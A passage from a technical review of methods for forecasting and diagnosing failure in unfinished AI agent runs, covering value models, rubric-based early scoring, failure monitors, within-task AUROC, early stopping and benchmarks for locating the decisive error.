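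If $h$ were exact, adding $g$ could not help pick the solution most likely to succeed, because the true chance of success already reflects past errors. The gains therefore suggest that the learned forecast is imperfect and that the correctness score makes up for some of its errors. $g$ is also useful in itself to a reviewer who cares whether the steps are sound, but the sum doesn't show which of the two scores is low.

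### Longer chains of reasoning

The solutions in Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments were at most 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) long, but newer reasoning models write far more. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured value error on solutions of up to 32,000 tokens. They took nine evenly spaced points in each of 16 solutions and estimated the value at each point from eight continuations. A standard value model had a mean squared error of 0.17 in the first third of a solution, 0.29 in the middle third and 0.05 in the last.

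The middle figure is remarkably bad, since always forecasting 0.5 would keep the squared error at or below 0.25. But the sample is small, and noise in the eight-continuation reference can raise each figure by up to about 0.03. The difference between the first and middle thirds is therefore uncertain, but the fall in the last third is large.

Manvi and colleagues then gave the value model up to 32 other attempts at the same problem, with their results. The errors fell to 0.08, 0.12 and 0.02. The position and the remaining distance hadn't changed, so more than half of the early error came from missing information about how the model attempting the problem fares on it. Supplying the correct answer helped training less than supplying the other attempts, because an answer doesn't show how that model tends to go wrong. Other attempts are available in training, where a model tries each problem many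 times, but a company that migrates its customer database once has none to supply.

Single steps remain hard to judge in longer solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, estimated the value at fixed fractions of each solution and tested whether a PPO value network could tell if the value had risen or fallen between neighbouring points. Training didn't help, as the network was right 50.3% of the time at the first check and 45.9% at the last. In one solution, the false claim that an equation had only one root cut the estimated chance of success by 0.99, but the network's score rose by 0.04.

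Noise in the estimates would also push such a result towards 50%, so in a further test with the solving model held fixed, Wang and colleagues looked separately at changes larger than the noise. A standard value network still got only 51.2% of those right, and their own design, which adds up a series of increments to get its score, got 53.9%. They didn't break these results down by position, so the results confirm that value networks struggle to judge individual steps but don't show whether early steps are harder to judge.

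*Reasoning Is Not a Race* (2025) found that on long chains, beam search guided by process reward models did not consistently beat methods that used none. It attributes this to the expected quality of the steps, which either peaks partway through or declines from the start. An evaluator's scores can therefore fall over the course of a solution because the steps are getting worse, even if the evaluator is as accurate as before.

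Studies also differ on where solutions go wrong, but their results are compatible. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, a wrong first step made a wrong final answer likely, especially on harder problems. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) finds that in failed solutions, the step after which the chance of success stays low typically comes late. A wrong first step may be a sign that the problem is hard for the model, and the model may still have several chances to recover before that later step. If so, a wrong first step would justify an early warning of failure, but correcting it might not be the only way to save the solution.

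### Why the curves disagree

These curves are affected by distance from the outcome, the novelty of the text and the question the evaluator is asked. No study varies one of these while holding the other two fixed, but the table shows what each design does separate.

| Study | Reference | Pattern from early to late | What the design separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | Results of games | Error falls | Nothing, since irreducible error and the network's own mistakes are mixed |
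| Kazemnejad and colleagues, Monte Carlo estimates | Value from 256 continuations | Error falls | The effect of distance on sampling, with no learned evaluator involved |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues, value network | Value from 256 continuations | Error rises | What a learned evaluator adds to the error, by comparison with the estimates above |
| Chen and colleagues | Wrong steps in PRMBench | Correctness model ahead early, value model ahead late | The kind of evaluator, on the same solutions |
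| Manvi and colleagues | Value from 8 continuations | Error peaks in the middle and is lowest late | The effect of missing information, at the same positions |

Early forecasts of the outcome are worse, and early Monte Carlo estimates are noisier, because the end is further away. But if solutions start alike and then diverge, later steps can be harder to judge because the text is less familiar to the evaluator. Distance from the end doesn't directly affect how hard it is to check whether a mathematical step is correct, since everything needed to check it has already been written.

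Measured against the true value, one of the two standard value networks did worst late and the other in the middle, so neither did worst at the beginning. The networks differ in too many ways to say why. The one that Manvi and colleagues tested went through its training data only once, which gave it less opportunity to memorise, and its solutions were up to 30 times longer. By the last third of a long solution, the model may already have written down an answer and started checking it, which would make the value much easier to estimate.

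A direct test of the memorisation account would compare prefixes with the same position and the same true value, half from problems the network had trained on and half from new ones. The closest result is AlphaGo's error of 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones, but Silver and colleagues didn't report that gap by move number.

Another problem with relative position is that it mixes long solutions with short ones. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, early errors did the most damage overall. But among cases with three or four steps left, errors carried through 29.4% of the time when they came early, 23.1% in the middle and 30.6% late. A late error can have that many steps after it only in a longer solution, and these cases came disproportionately from a set of hard reasoning tasks where errors often carry through wherever they occur. According to the paper, difficulty mattered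 more than position, and a proper test would need to control for position, steps remaining and difficulty together. None of the error curves in the table controls for all three.

### What games and proofs leave out

Go players see the whole board, and a mathematical solution contains everything needed to continue it, so Kazemnejad and colleagues can restart a model from any step by giving it the text so far. To restart the database migration at step 4, researchers would need the transcript, the database as it stood then, the server's settings and the orders that customers were about to place. If they can't restore all of that, even a reference value from 256 continuations applies to a somewhat different situation from the one the agent faced.

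The environment also adds text that no evaluator could have memorised. By step 60, the migration's transcript contains error messages, file listings and query results specific to this company. If novelty made the value network worse in mathematics, it could reduce an evaluator's accuracy more in agent runs. But these results also give the evaluator new evidence about the world, such as a failed test at step 95, whereas each new line of a proof only works out what the problem already implied.

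This difference weakens the most encouraging result for early review, the correctness model's lead in the early steps on PRMBench. A good enough checker can find an error in a line of algebra as soon as the model writes it, because the checker only has to determine whether the line follows from the one before. But an agent's transcript may lack the fact that determines whether an action is correct, as with the two similarly named database copies. A correctness model then can't judge the action until the agent or the reviewer runs a check.

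## Forecasting the outcome of unfinished agent runs

Restarting an agent hundreds of times from the same prefix usually costs too much, so most studies of agents compare each early forecast with the single outcome that followed it. This can make an evaluator look much better at judging early actions than it is.

### What a single outcome can test

Suppose one evaluator gives the migration a 76% chance of success after step 4, another gives it 95%, and the run succeeds. The second forecast looks better on this run, even if the true chance was 76%. Yao and colleagues argue that researchers can't reliably measure accuracy at a prefix, because they never observe the true chance of success there and the completed run gives them only one yes-or-no sample of it. Restarting the agent from the same prefix would give them more samples. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Executable Prefix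 Values for Locating Agent Failures* by rebuilding intermediate states of failed runs, mainly to find where those runs went wrong.

Although each run has only one outcome, researchers can still measure how well an evaluator ranks many runs. They usually use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

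Like a high explained variance in the mathematics experiments, a high AUROC may only mean that the evaluator recognises hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives the example of an agent that attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A forecast that gives every attempt its task's success rate has an AUROC of 0.90, even though it ignores what the agent did in each attempt. Its AUROC falls to 0.5 if we compare only attempts at the same task, because those attempts all have the same score. In two large collections of runs, more than 99.93% of the pairs compared in the ordinary AUROC came from different tasks. The *within-task AUROC*, which compares only attempts by the same agent at the same task, better measures whether an evaluator can tell a good start from a bad one.

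Even a perfect evaluator's within-task AUROC may be low early in a run. Let $p$ be the agent's success rate on a task, and let $V$ and $V'$ be the values of two independent attempts at the same step. Weighting each pair of attempts by the chance that one succeeds and the other fails gives a perfect evaluator an AUROC of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|V-V'|}{4p(1-p)}.$$

If an agent succeeds half the time, and at some step half of its attempts have a 0.55 chance of success and the rest have 0.45, the best possible AUROC at that step is 0.55. If the chances are 0.72 and 0.28, the best possible AUROC is 0.72. That wider split has the variance we would expect at step 20 of a 100-step run if every step moved the chance of success equally. A measured AUROC of 0.55 could therefore come from an excellent evaluator when the attempts differ little in their chance of success, or from a poor evaluator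 when they differ more.

### Choosing among eight attempts

Yao and colleagues avoided the measurement problem by using an evaluator to choose among unfinished runs and counting how many of the chosen runs succeeded. Their method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), uses *rubrics*, lists of weighted criteria that an LLM writes for a specific stage of a specific task.

The agent makes eight attempts at a task and pauses each after 20 steps. The same LLM that powers the agent reads all eight and writes criteria that distinguish them, each with a scale from 1 to 5. In one task on the testing tool pytest, for example, a criterion rewards the agent for working out which installed copy of pytest it is running. The LLM then scores every attempt on each criterion and cites evidence from the transcript. If $r_k$ is the score on criterion $k$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $w_k$ is its weight, the attempt's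 score is

$$s(h_t) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, r_k(h_t)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

When attempts tie, the LLM writes further criteria to separate them.

The LLM also receives six lessons from other tasks. To produce them, the researchers collected groups of attempts in which the judge had ranked most pairs wrongly. They showed a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which attempts had passed the tests, and it wrote a lesson about which evidence to trust. The researchers kept the lesson only if it improved the judge's ranking of that group. Between 51% and 60% of the lessons the LLM received came from the same software project as the task being judged.

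For cutoffs later than step 20, the method becomes a search. The agent extends the best attempts by another 20 steps, again producing eight continuations. The search drops any continuation that scores worse than the prefix it came from. At the cutoff, the agent finishes the highest-scoring attempt, and the hidden tests determine whether it solved the task.

The experiment covered all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and two openly available models, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Qwen 3.6 27B. Choosing one of eight complete runs at random solved 58.6% of tasks with Nemotron and 64.5% with Qwen. A perfect selector, which always picks a successful run if there is one, would have solved 76.2% and 78.6%. The table compares CER with the OpenHands critic, a value model trained on other coding runs with temporal-difference learning. The critic read the first part of each complete run and chose one of the eight.

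| Steps read | Critic, Nemotron | CER, Nemotron | Critic, Qwen | CER, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 64.2% | 68.6% |
| 40 | 58.4% | 65.2% | 64.0% | 70.2% |
| 60 | 60.4% | 67.6% | 63.4% | 71.4% |
| 80 | 59.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% | 71.0% |

At step 20, the critic did worse than random choice on both models, but by less than one point, too little to distinguish from chance. It never beat random choice by more than 1.8 points. At step 20, CER achieved 35% of the possible gain over random choice on Nemotron and 29% on Qwen. If we treat the 500 tasks as a sample, each percentage has a standard error of about two points, so CER's early gains are probably real but imprecisely measured.

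Step 20 is also the cleanest test of early judgement, because the search hasn't begun. At later cutoffs, part of the gain may come from exploring more continuations of good attempts. The perfect selector is too high a ceiling for any early evaluator, because its choice is based on how all eight runs ended. A perfect value model at step 20 could choose the most promising prefix, but that run might still fail.

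Some of the "unfinished" runs had already finished. With Qwen, all eight candidates were still in progress on 386 of the 500 tasks at step 20, 98 at step 40 and only four at step 80. On the 386 tasks from step 20, CER solved 63.7%, slightly less than the 64.8% for the strongest rubric method that read complete runs. On the 453 comparable Nemotron tasks, CER led by 62.9% to 61.1%. Yao and colleagues don't report results for random choice on these subsets, so CER's gain over it on tasks with no finished candidates is unknown.

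A further test on 100 tasks suggests that most of the early signal comes from comparing attempts. When the LLM wrote a separate rubric for each attempt without seeing the others, the attempt it chose at step 20 solved 60% of tasks with Nemotron and 65% with Qwen. When it compared the attempts together, the attempt it chose solved 63% and 73%. An average attempt solved about 58% and 68%, so scoring attempts separately helped little or not at all, although 100 tasks are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

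### What the early scores measure

In a second experiment, Yao and colleagues used scores from the first 40 steps to train a smaller agent, Qwen 3.5 9B. This time GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the rubrics for each training task after it was shown which past attempts had passed the tests. During training, the researchers compared 21,938 pairs of attempts that were at the same task but had different test results. The attempt with the higher score had the better test result in 60.9% of pairs, and this share ranged from 53.9% to 70.1% during training. Some of the disagreements may be the judge's mistakes, but others may reflect good work that the tests don't measure, or later steps that the judge didn't have access to.

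Even this moderate agreement was useful for training. Averaged over three splits of the benchmark, the agent trained on 40-step scores solved 51.6% of new tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on final test results. Training on the 40-step scores also used about half as many tokens. On one split, the untrained agent solved 44.6% of new tasks, and training on scores from the first 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps raised this to 48.1%, 48.3%, 49.8% and 52.7%, respectively.

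The larger gains came once the scored part included changes to the code. In a sample of 500 runs by this agent, the median first edit came at step 22 and the median first check of an edit at step 28. Before that, the agent was mostly looking around. Looking in the right places was only a weak predictor of success. The share of the files in the correct fix that the agent had opened or changed never predicted success with an AUROC above 0.61, even though computing that share requires knowing the correct fix.

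CER's scores also rise as a run gets longer. The researchers scored one Nemotron run per task every ten steps, without comparing it with other attempts. The mean score climbed from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the final outcomes were the same throughout. The average of accurate forecasts would have stayed equal to the success rate. The scores' cross-entropy, a measure of error that heavily penalises confident mistakes, rose from 0.755 to 3.514. Even at step 10, this was worse than the 0.693 that would come from always forecasting 0.5.

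A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 during one run is therefore no evidence that the run is going better. An alarm that goes off whenever the score falls below a fixed level would also tend to go off early in a run, when all scores are low. The scores are suited to ranking attempts that have reached the same step, which is how CER uses them.

Two other observations help explain why early ranking works at all. First, the smaller agent's choices vary more at the start of a run. The entropy of its token probabilities, which is higher when the model spreads probability over more options, averaged 0.399 nats in turns 1–40 and 0.312 in turns 41–80. More variation gives an evaluator more differences to compare, though many of them, such as the order in which the agent opens files, may not matter. Second, the researchers read transcripts and found that agents often correct small mistakes but seldom abandon a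 wrong first idea about the cause of a bug. An evaluator that recognises the wrong idea at step 20 can then forecast failure with some confidence. The researchers don't report how often agents keep a wrong first idea.

### Alarms during the run

An online failure monitor has no rival attempts to compare. PrefixGuard, the monitor that Huang and colleagues built, is a small recurrent network that scores each step without calling an LLM. (AgentForesight, a related system, looks for the decisive error instead of forecasting failure.)

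The researchers trained and tested PrefixGuard on more than 62,000 recorded runs from four benchmarks. These cover tasks on websites (WebArena), customer service (τ²-Bench), varied tasks for agents with written guides (SkillsBench), and command-line work (TerminalBench). For a warning horizon of $H$ steps, a prefix is labeled 1 in training if the run fails and has at most $H$ steps left. The table shows *recall*, the share of failed runs that triggered an alarm before their last step, and *lead*, the share of a failed run that remained when the alarm went off. Lead is averaged over all failed runs, with missed runs counted as zero.

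| Benchmark (mean steps per run) | $H=3$: recall, lead | $H=8$ or $9$: recall, lead | $H=\infty$: recall, lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (9) | 51%, 4% | 55%, 10% | 66%, 40% |
| τ²-Bench (16) | 99.7%, 17% | 99%, 26% | 88%, 55% |
| SkillsBench (32) | 74%, 6% | 55%, 13% | 70%, 56% |
| TerminalBench (37) | 96%, 22% | 94%, 32% | 88%, 62% |

With thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate, the actual rate on new runs was between 7% and 12% in the settings shown.

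A longer horizon gave earlier warnings on every benchmark but often caught fewer failures. With $H=3$, only the last four prefixes of a failed 37-step run are labeled risky. With $H=\infty$, all 37 are, including the first, which may look just like the first prefix of a successful run. The monitor then learns from nearly identical texts with opposite labels, and can do no better than predict the average failure rate for such texts. Noisy risk estimates also affect the threshold, which depends on the highest score each successful run reaches at any step. If scores often spike briefly during successful runs, the threshold must go up, and some failed runs no longer reach it.

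High recall is of little use if the alarm comes near the end of the run. A simple detector that looked for unusual mixes of actions caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but it raised the alarm with only 4–8% of the run left, or one to three steps before the end of a 37-step run.

The researchers also asked an LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to judge 200 prefixes per benchmark without any training for the task. They used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well it ranked the prefixes by risk. Random scoring would give an area equal to the share of prefixes that are risky.

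| Benchmark | Random scores | LLM judge | PrefixGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| SkillsBench | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| TerminalBench | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

The judge was close to random on SkillsBench and TerminalBench. But it had to predict whether a run would both fail and end within three steps, and PrefixGuard had thousands of examples from which to learn when runs on each benchmark tend to end. The judge might have done better if it only had to predict eventual failure.

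PrefixGuard's long leads are also hard to interpret, because every test task appeared in the training data. A monitor could learn that a certain task usually fails and raise the alarm as soon as it recognises it. This could work well on τ²-Bench, where *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* forecast each run using only the results of the same agent's other attempts at the same task. The median AUROC over 18 groups of runs was 0.855. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured PrefixGuard's performance on unseen tasks and agents.

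### Hard tasks or bad starts

Studies with many attempts at each task can distinguish a hard task from a bad start. The table shows results from *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* for about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama-3 models. The evaluator used features such as error messages, repetition and variety of tools.

| Turns read | AUROC over all runs | Within-task AUROC |
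|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The within-task figure rises steadily, as expected if runs are harder to judge early on. It also rises between turns 1 and 10 in the runs that lasted at least ten turns, so short runs dropping out can't explain all of the rise.

The same method gave no usable signal for a stronger agent, Qwen3-Coder. Over 67,074 runs, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the same runs and about 80,000 more from three other combinations of model and software, and measures progress in tokens of transcript. For Qwen3-Coder, the within-task AUROC was about 0.50 up to 20,000 tokens, 0.52 at 30,000, 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000, by which point only 23% of runs were still going. For the other three combinations,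 it was still at chance at 40,000 tokens.

By 20,000 tokens, the agent had already run a test in 88% of the Qwen3-Coder runs and edited code in 33%. Srinivasan and colleagues also tried a language model with 0.6 billion parameters and an evaluator trained only on differences between attempts at the same task, but neither beat chance. Even after the runs had finished, comparing each run's final edits with the correct fix separated successes from failures with a within-task AUROC of only 0.62.

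Failure may be harder to foresee in better agents. Among the 17 models in *Disentangling Task Difficulty*, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The individual figures are unreliable because that data set has only about 60 informative pairs per model, but the Llama-3 models show the same trend, with 0.64 for the smallest and 0.57 for the largest at turn 10. Weak agents may fail in more obvious ways, such as repeating a command that doesn't work.

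An evaluator with access to the model's internal activations might detect more than one that reads only the transcript. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, report that simple probes on these activations predict failure from the first round of interaction. They use the probes to stop runs early while keeping a chosen share of the successful ones. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty*, probes on two coding agents could barely distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task (mean AUROCs of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance), but they identified the software project almost perfectly. The two results are compatible if the early signal mostly reflects which task the agent has. The studies also used different agents and environments, so neither result rules out the other.

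An agent's own uncertainty also predicts the outcome poorly early in a run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested five measures of it across 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through the runs, none had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. The best measure, the agent's stated confidence, rose to 0.85 only when the run was complete.

Evaluating a monitor after a percentage of each run can distort the result, because the cutoff depends on the run's final length, which nobody knows while the run is still going. One published monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 after 25% of each run, but 0.57 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of text. Final length alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.61, and the percentage cutoff had leaked some of that information to the monitor.

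### When stopping early pays

Acting on a weak forecast could still help if stopping a run lost little useful work and a new attempt were likely to do better. Srinivasan and colleagues tested this with recorded runs. They stopped low-scoring attempts at 20,000 tokens and replaced each with another recorded attempt at the same task, within a shared budget. In one group with a budget of 75,000 tokens, letting every run continue solved 28.7% of tasks, while stopping the lower-scoring half solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens. Across 224 combinations of agent, budget, threshold and stopping rule, continuing was better in 216 and tied in seven. Restarting discards the exploration already done and leaves less budget for the new attempt.

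The evaluator beat random stopping by up to two points in some groups. Almost all of that gain came from stopping fewer runs on easy tasks. Choosing between attempts at the same task contributed between −0.11 and +0.24 points.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty* simulates a monitor that stops one coding agent's runs at turn 5, and finds that stopping helps only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reaches about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Choosing which tasks to attempt was far more effective. With a budget of two million tokens, another agent solved 53 tasks when every task got an equal turn, and 162 when tasks were prioritized using a different model's success rates.

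Some methods do save money, but they tend to act later or keep the earlier work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) blocks alarms during the opening steps because early scores are too noisy. It can also pass the stopped run's edits to the next attempt. With one agent, passing on the edits raised the share of tasks solved from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from nothing gave 66.8%.

The evaluator in *Divergent Paths* (2026) stops a run only when it is at least 90% confident of either success or failure. On τ²-Bench, it stopped 45% of runs, predicted the outcome correctly in 84% of those, and saved 20% of all steps. On BFCLv3, a benchmark of function calls, it stopped 37% of runs, predicted the outcome correctly in 90% of those, and saved 16% of all steps. If the stopped runs were of typical length, it stopped them a little after halfway on average. On a third benchmark, AgentClinic, its forecasts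 were near chance at every confidence level.

An agent can also predict its own failure. In *BAGEN* (2026), stopping a run whenever the agent called its task infeasible saved 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. One weakness the study found was that agents recognized failure late, so the savings probably don't depend on the first few steps.

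### How much the first steps reveal

The first 20 steps of a coding run contain some information about which attempt will succeed, since CER chose better than chance at that point. The evaluators that found none were much less capable, so their failure doesn't prove that the attempts were equally promising. Some only counted actions, and the small language model read at most 4,096 tokens at a time. CER's gain over chance is averaged across all 500 tasks, including those on which all eight attempts would have had the same result, so its gain on the remaining tasks must have been larger.

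But CER had eight attempts to compare, lessons that often came from the same project, and 20 steps to read. The closest measurement to step 4 of the migration is the within-task AUROC of 0.54 for the Llama-3 agents after five turns. For an agent that succeeds half the time, a perfect evaluator would get this result if half the attempts had a 54% chance of success from that point and the rest had 46%. Researchers would need several hundred continuations of each attempt to confirm such a small gap. The real gap could be larger if the evaluator missed something, and researchers could find out only by restarting the agents from those early prefixes.

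For a strong agent with a single attempt, a forecast at step 4 will mostly reflect how hard the task is. That can help a company decide whether to give the migration to an agent, or how much to budget for it. But the forecast would barely change if the agent had made a proper export instead of copying the live files.

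## Finding the decisive error in failed agent runs

Researchers who debug agents search failed runs for the *decisive error*, the step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Their data sets show where runs go wrong and how often judges notice, but the people and models that labeled the runs mostly knew how each one had ended.

### A definition that picks the first step

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, define the decisive error formally. Let $C(h)$ be the set of correct actions available after prefix $h$. In terms of action values, their decisive error is at step

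$$k^* = \min\left\{k : \max_{a \in C(h_{k-1})} Q^{\pi}(h_{k-1},a) > 0\right\},$$

the earliest step at which some correct action leaves the agent any chance of success.

Read literally, this formula picks step 1 of almost any failed run, because it requires only that a correct action at that step could have led to success. That is true whenever the agent is capable of the job, even if its original action was sensible. Suppose the migration fails, and the agent's first action was to read the database's documentation. The formula would still pick that step as the decisive error. The *last* step that meets the condition would be more informative, since it marks the agent's last chance to save the run.

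*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier definition, which covers only steps that someone has already judged to be mistakes. A mistake is decisive if the run would succeed once that step was replaced with a correct action and the later actions were adjusted to be correct too. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. But on a solvable task the first mistake always qualifies, because every step before it was correct and every later step is corrected too. The first mistake is therefore labeled decisive even if the agent would have recovered from it.

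Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* and found that agents recovered and solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. In about 43% of the failed runs, annotators found no single mistake to mark, and the failure built up gradually.

A value-based definition of a decisive error would compare the same agent's chance of success after the original action and after the corrected one. If the chance is 0.1 after the original and 0.8 after the correction, the step was decisive, and running the agent eight times from each would nearly always reveal the difference. The runs from the original action are an essential control, because an agent that solves a task half the time may succeed on a second attempt without any correction.

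Choosing the earliest error also shifts blame towards the start of the run. Suppose the agent deletes a table at step 60 without copying it first, then finds that the backup from step 4 won't restore. A proper export at step 4 would have saved the run, and so would a check at step 60. Both errors pass the test, but under the rule, only step 4 counts as the decisive error.

### People, injected errors and votes

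Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a data set called Who&When from failures of 127 multi-agent systems, in which several LLM agents with different roles share a task. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failures, nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure of 15–30% of their first labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, so a failure can have a single agreed label and still be ambiguous. When a run contained several mistakes, they had to pick the most severe, which may not be the earliest.

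People agreed fairly well in two later data sets. Rahman and colleagues had two annotators locate the first mistake in each run, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), pairs of experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs and agreed on 89.1% of them. The experts could consult official solutions and labels from three LLMs. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without the LLM labels and matched 84.1% of the original labels, so the LLMs' influence was probably modest. But annotators who all know how a run ended can agree on a label that none of them would have given when the step was taken.

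Injecting errors removes the doubt about which step is wrong. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues took successful runs, replaced a randomly chosen step in each with a faulty one, and kept only the runs that then failed. Agents have more time to recover from an early error, so the remaining runs probably overrepresent late errors. The inserted errors can also be more obvious than many real mistakes. In one example, a tool reports that all tests passed, and the inserted step then claims that the code has an off-by-one error.

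For runs that had failed naturally, the same researchers asked GPT-5.4 five times to propose decisive errors and three times to check each proposal. They accepted a label if at least two checks supported it. Because every check came from the same model, it could repeat the same misreading and approve a wrong label. In the prompts, the researchers supplied the correct answer, asked for causes as early as possible, and discouraged choosing the final step.

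Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) built *ToolPRMBench*, a set of 984 pairs of actions, one right and one wrong, that follow the same history. For some pairs, they followed a reference solution up to some step and asked a model for the next action. If that action differed in substance from the reference, they treated it as wrong, which can penalise a valid alternative. For other pairs, an LLM compared a failed run with a reference solution, picked the first wrong step and wrote a correction. Three LLMs then voted on each pair. People agreed with the result on 96 of 100 sampled pairs.

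### Where the errors fall

Where the first mistake occurs depends heavily on the task. The table shows the failed runs in TRAVERSE, the benchmark Rahman and colleagues built from their data.

| Task | Median length of a failed run | Median step of the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software issues (SWE-bench) | 23 steps | 14 |
| Command-line work (TerminalBench) | 24 steps | 7 |
| Analysing biological data (BixBench) | 9.5 steps | 2.5 |

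An evaluator that checked only the first ten steps would miss most of the first mistakes in the software runs. It would see more than half of those in the command-line runs, but might not recognise them as mistakes.

Fan and colleagues also found large differences between tasks. On HotpotQA and GAIA, where agents mostly answer questions by searching for information, many first errors came at step 1, often when the agent made a malformed tool call or had no workable search strategy. On τ²-Bench, agents tended to start well and go wrong later by breaking a policy or misunderstanding a customer's new request.

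In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' collection, errors came mostly in the second half of coding runs, throughout mathematics runs, and early in open-ended tasks such as web research. This pattern may reflect the labelling as much as the tasks. The researchers injected all 247 coding errors, and two of their three fault types for coding, skipping a check and misreading a test result, naturally occur late in a run. In the open-ended tasks, 322 of the 470 errors came from LLM votes, and the prompts for those votes favoured early causes.

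Early mistakes also differ in kind from later ones. Rahman and colleagues used LLM judges to sort 6,967 mistakes by type. Tool and environment faults, such as a missing dependency or a wrong assumption about installed software, made up 14% of mistakes in the first third of a run and about 3% in the last third. A reviewer can often check for these faults immediately, without predicting what happens later. Reasoning and planning errors, which were harder to identify with a simple check, made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Invalid and repeated commands were more common overall, but they usually followed from an earlier error.

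Mistakes also came in clusters. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software runs and 5.3% in command-line runs. After a wrong step, those rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of this increase may come from hard tasks, where agents make more mistakes at every stage, so the increase doesn't measure how often one error causes the next.

### Judges that can read the whole run

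LLM judges are poor at locating these errors even in finished runs. On Who&When, Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three methods: giving a judge the whole transcript, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. On runs from a mature, hand-built system, step accuracy was at most 8.8%.

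Rahman and colleagues tested six more recent models on complete runs. The best result for locating the first mistake exactly was 26.8% on failed software runs, 32.3% on command-line runs and 63.2% on biological data analysis. Judges often came close to the right step. GPT-5.5, for example, found it exactly in 21.9% of the software runs and was within three steps in 48.7%. However, a harmless inspection and an irreversible command can be only three steps apart.

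Longer runs seem harder to diagnose, but the evidence is mixed in quality. The biological runs are much shorter than the others, so even a random guess would be right more often. Rahman and colleagues report that location errors also grow with length within each type of task, but their paper has a placeholder where the supporting figure should be. Fan and colleagues found that accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points on the longest quarter of runs in each of their data sets, although long runs may also come from harder tasks.

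In AgentProcessBench, a judge labels each step +1 if it is correct and useful, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but makes little progress. For example, opening a valid link that returns an error would get a 0. Once the agent makes a mistake, later steps that depend on it also get −1 until the agent corrects it or moves to an independent part of the task. The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, matched 81.6% of the step labels. It correctly identified the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. Because that figure includes runs without errors, it isn't comparable with the TRAVERSE results.

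Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of two judges, one proprietary and one open, and found that both called too many steps correct. The judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled correct. Fan and colleagues suggest that it often becomes clear only later whether an exploratory step was useful, when the agent uses what it found or doesn't. If so, the problem should be worst early on, when agents explore most. In TRAVERSE, by contrast, annotators could mark a decision as the first mistake only if it changed the state of the task, so reading the wrong file never counts, even if it sends the agent in the wrong direction.

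Not every model is biased towards answering "correct". In Rahman and colleagues' tests on software runs, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 31.7% of the failed runs. GPT-5.5 flagged 82.0% of them, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had no error.

ToolPRMBench comes closer to early judgement, since it gives the evaluator only the history and two possible actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right action in 75.1% of pairs and GPT-5 in 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. An evaluator with four billion parameters, trained partly on data from the same benchmark, reached 78.6%. On the function-call pairs from BFCL, the two general models scored 45.9% and 44.1%. In one of these pairs, the agent has to change directory before copying files, because its copy tool works only within the current directory.

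These low scores are odd, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 had also served on the panel that checked the labels. There they judged whether the action already marked as right was better, whereas in the test they had to choose between two unmarked actions. They may have accepted labels they wouldn't have reached on their own, which would make the panel a weaker check than it seems.

### Auditing a run before it ends

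A live auditor has to judge the steps taken so far without knowing what comes next or whether the run will fail. AgentForesight does this after every step, and when it raises an alarm, it also has to identify the step that went wrong.

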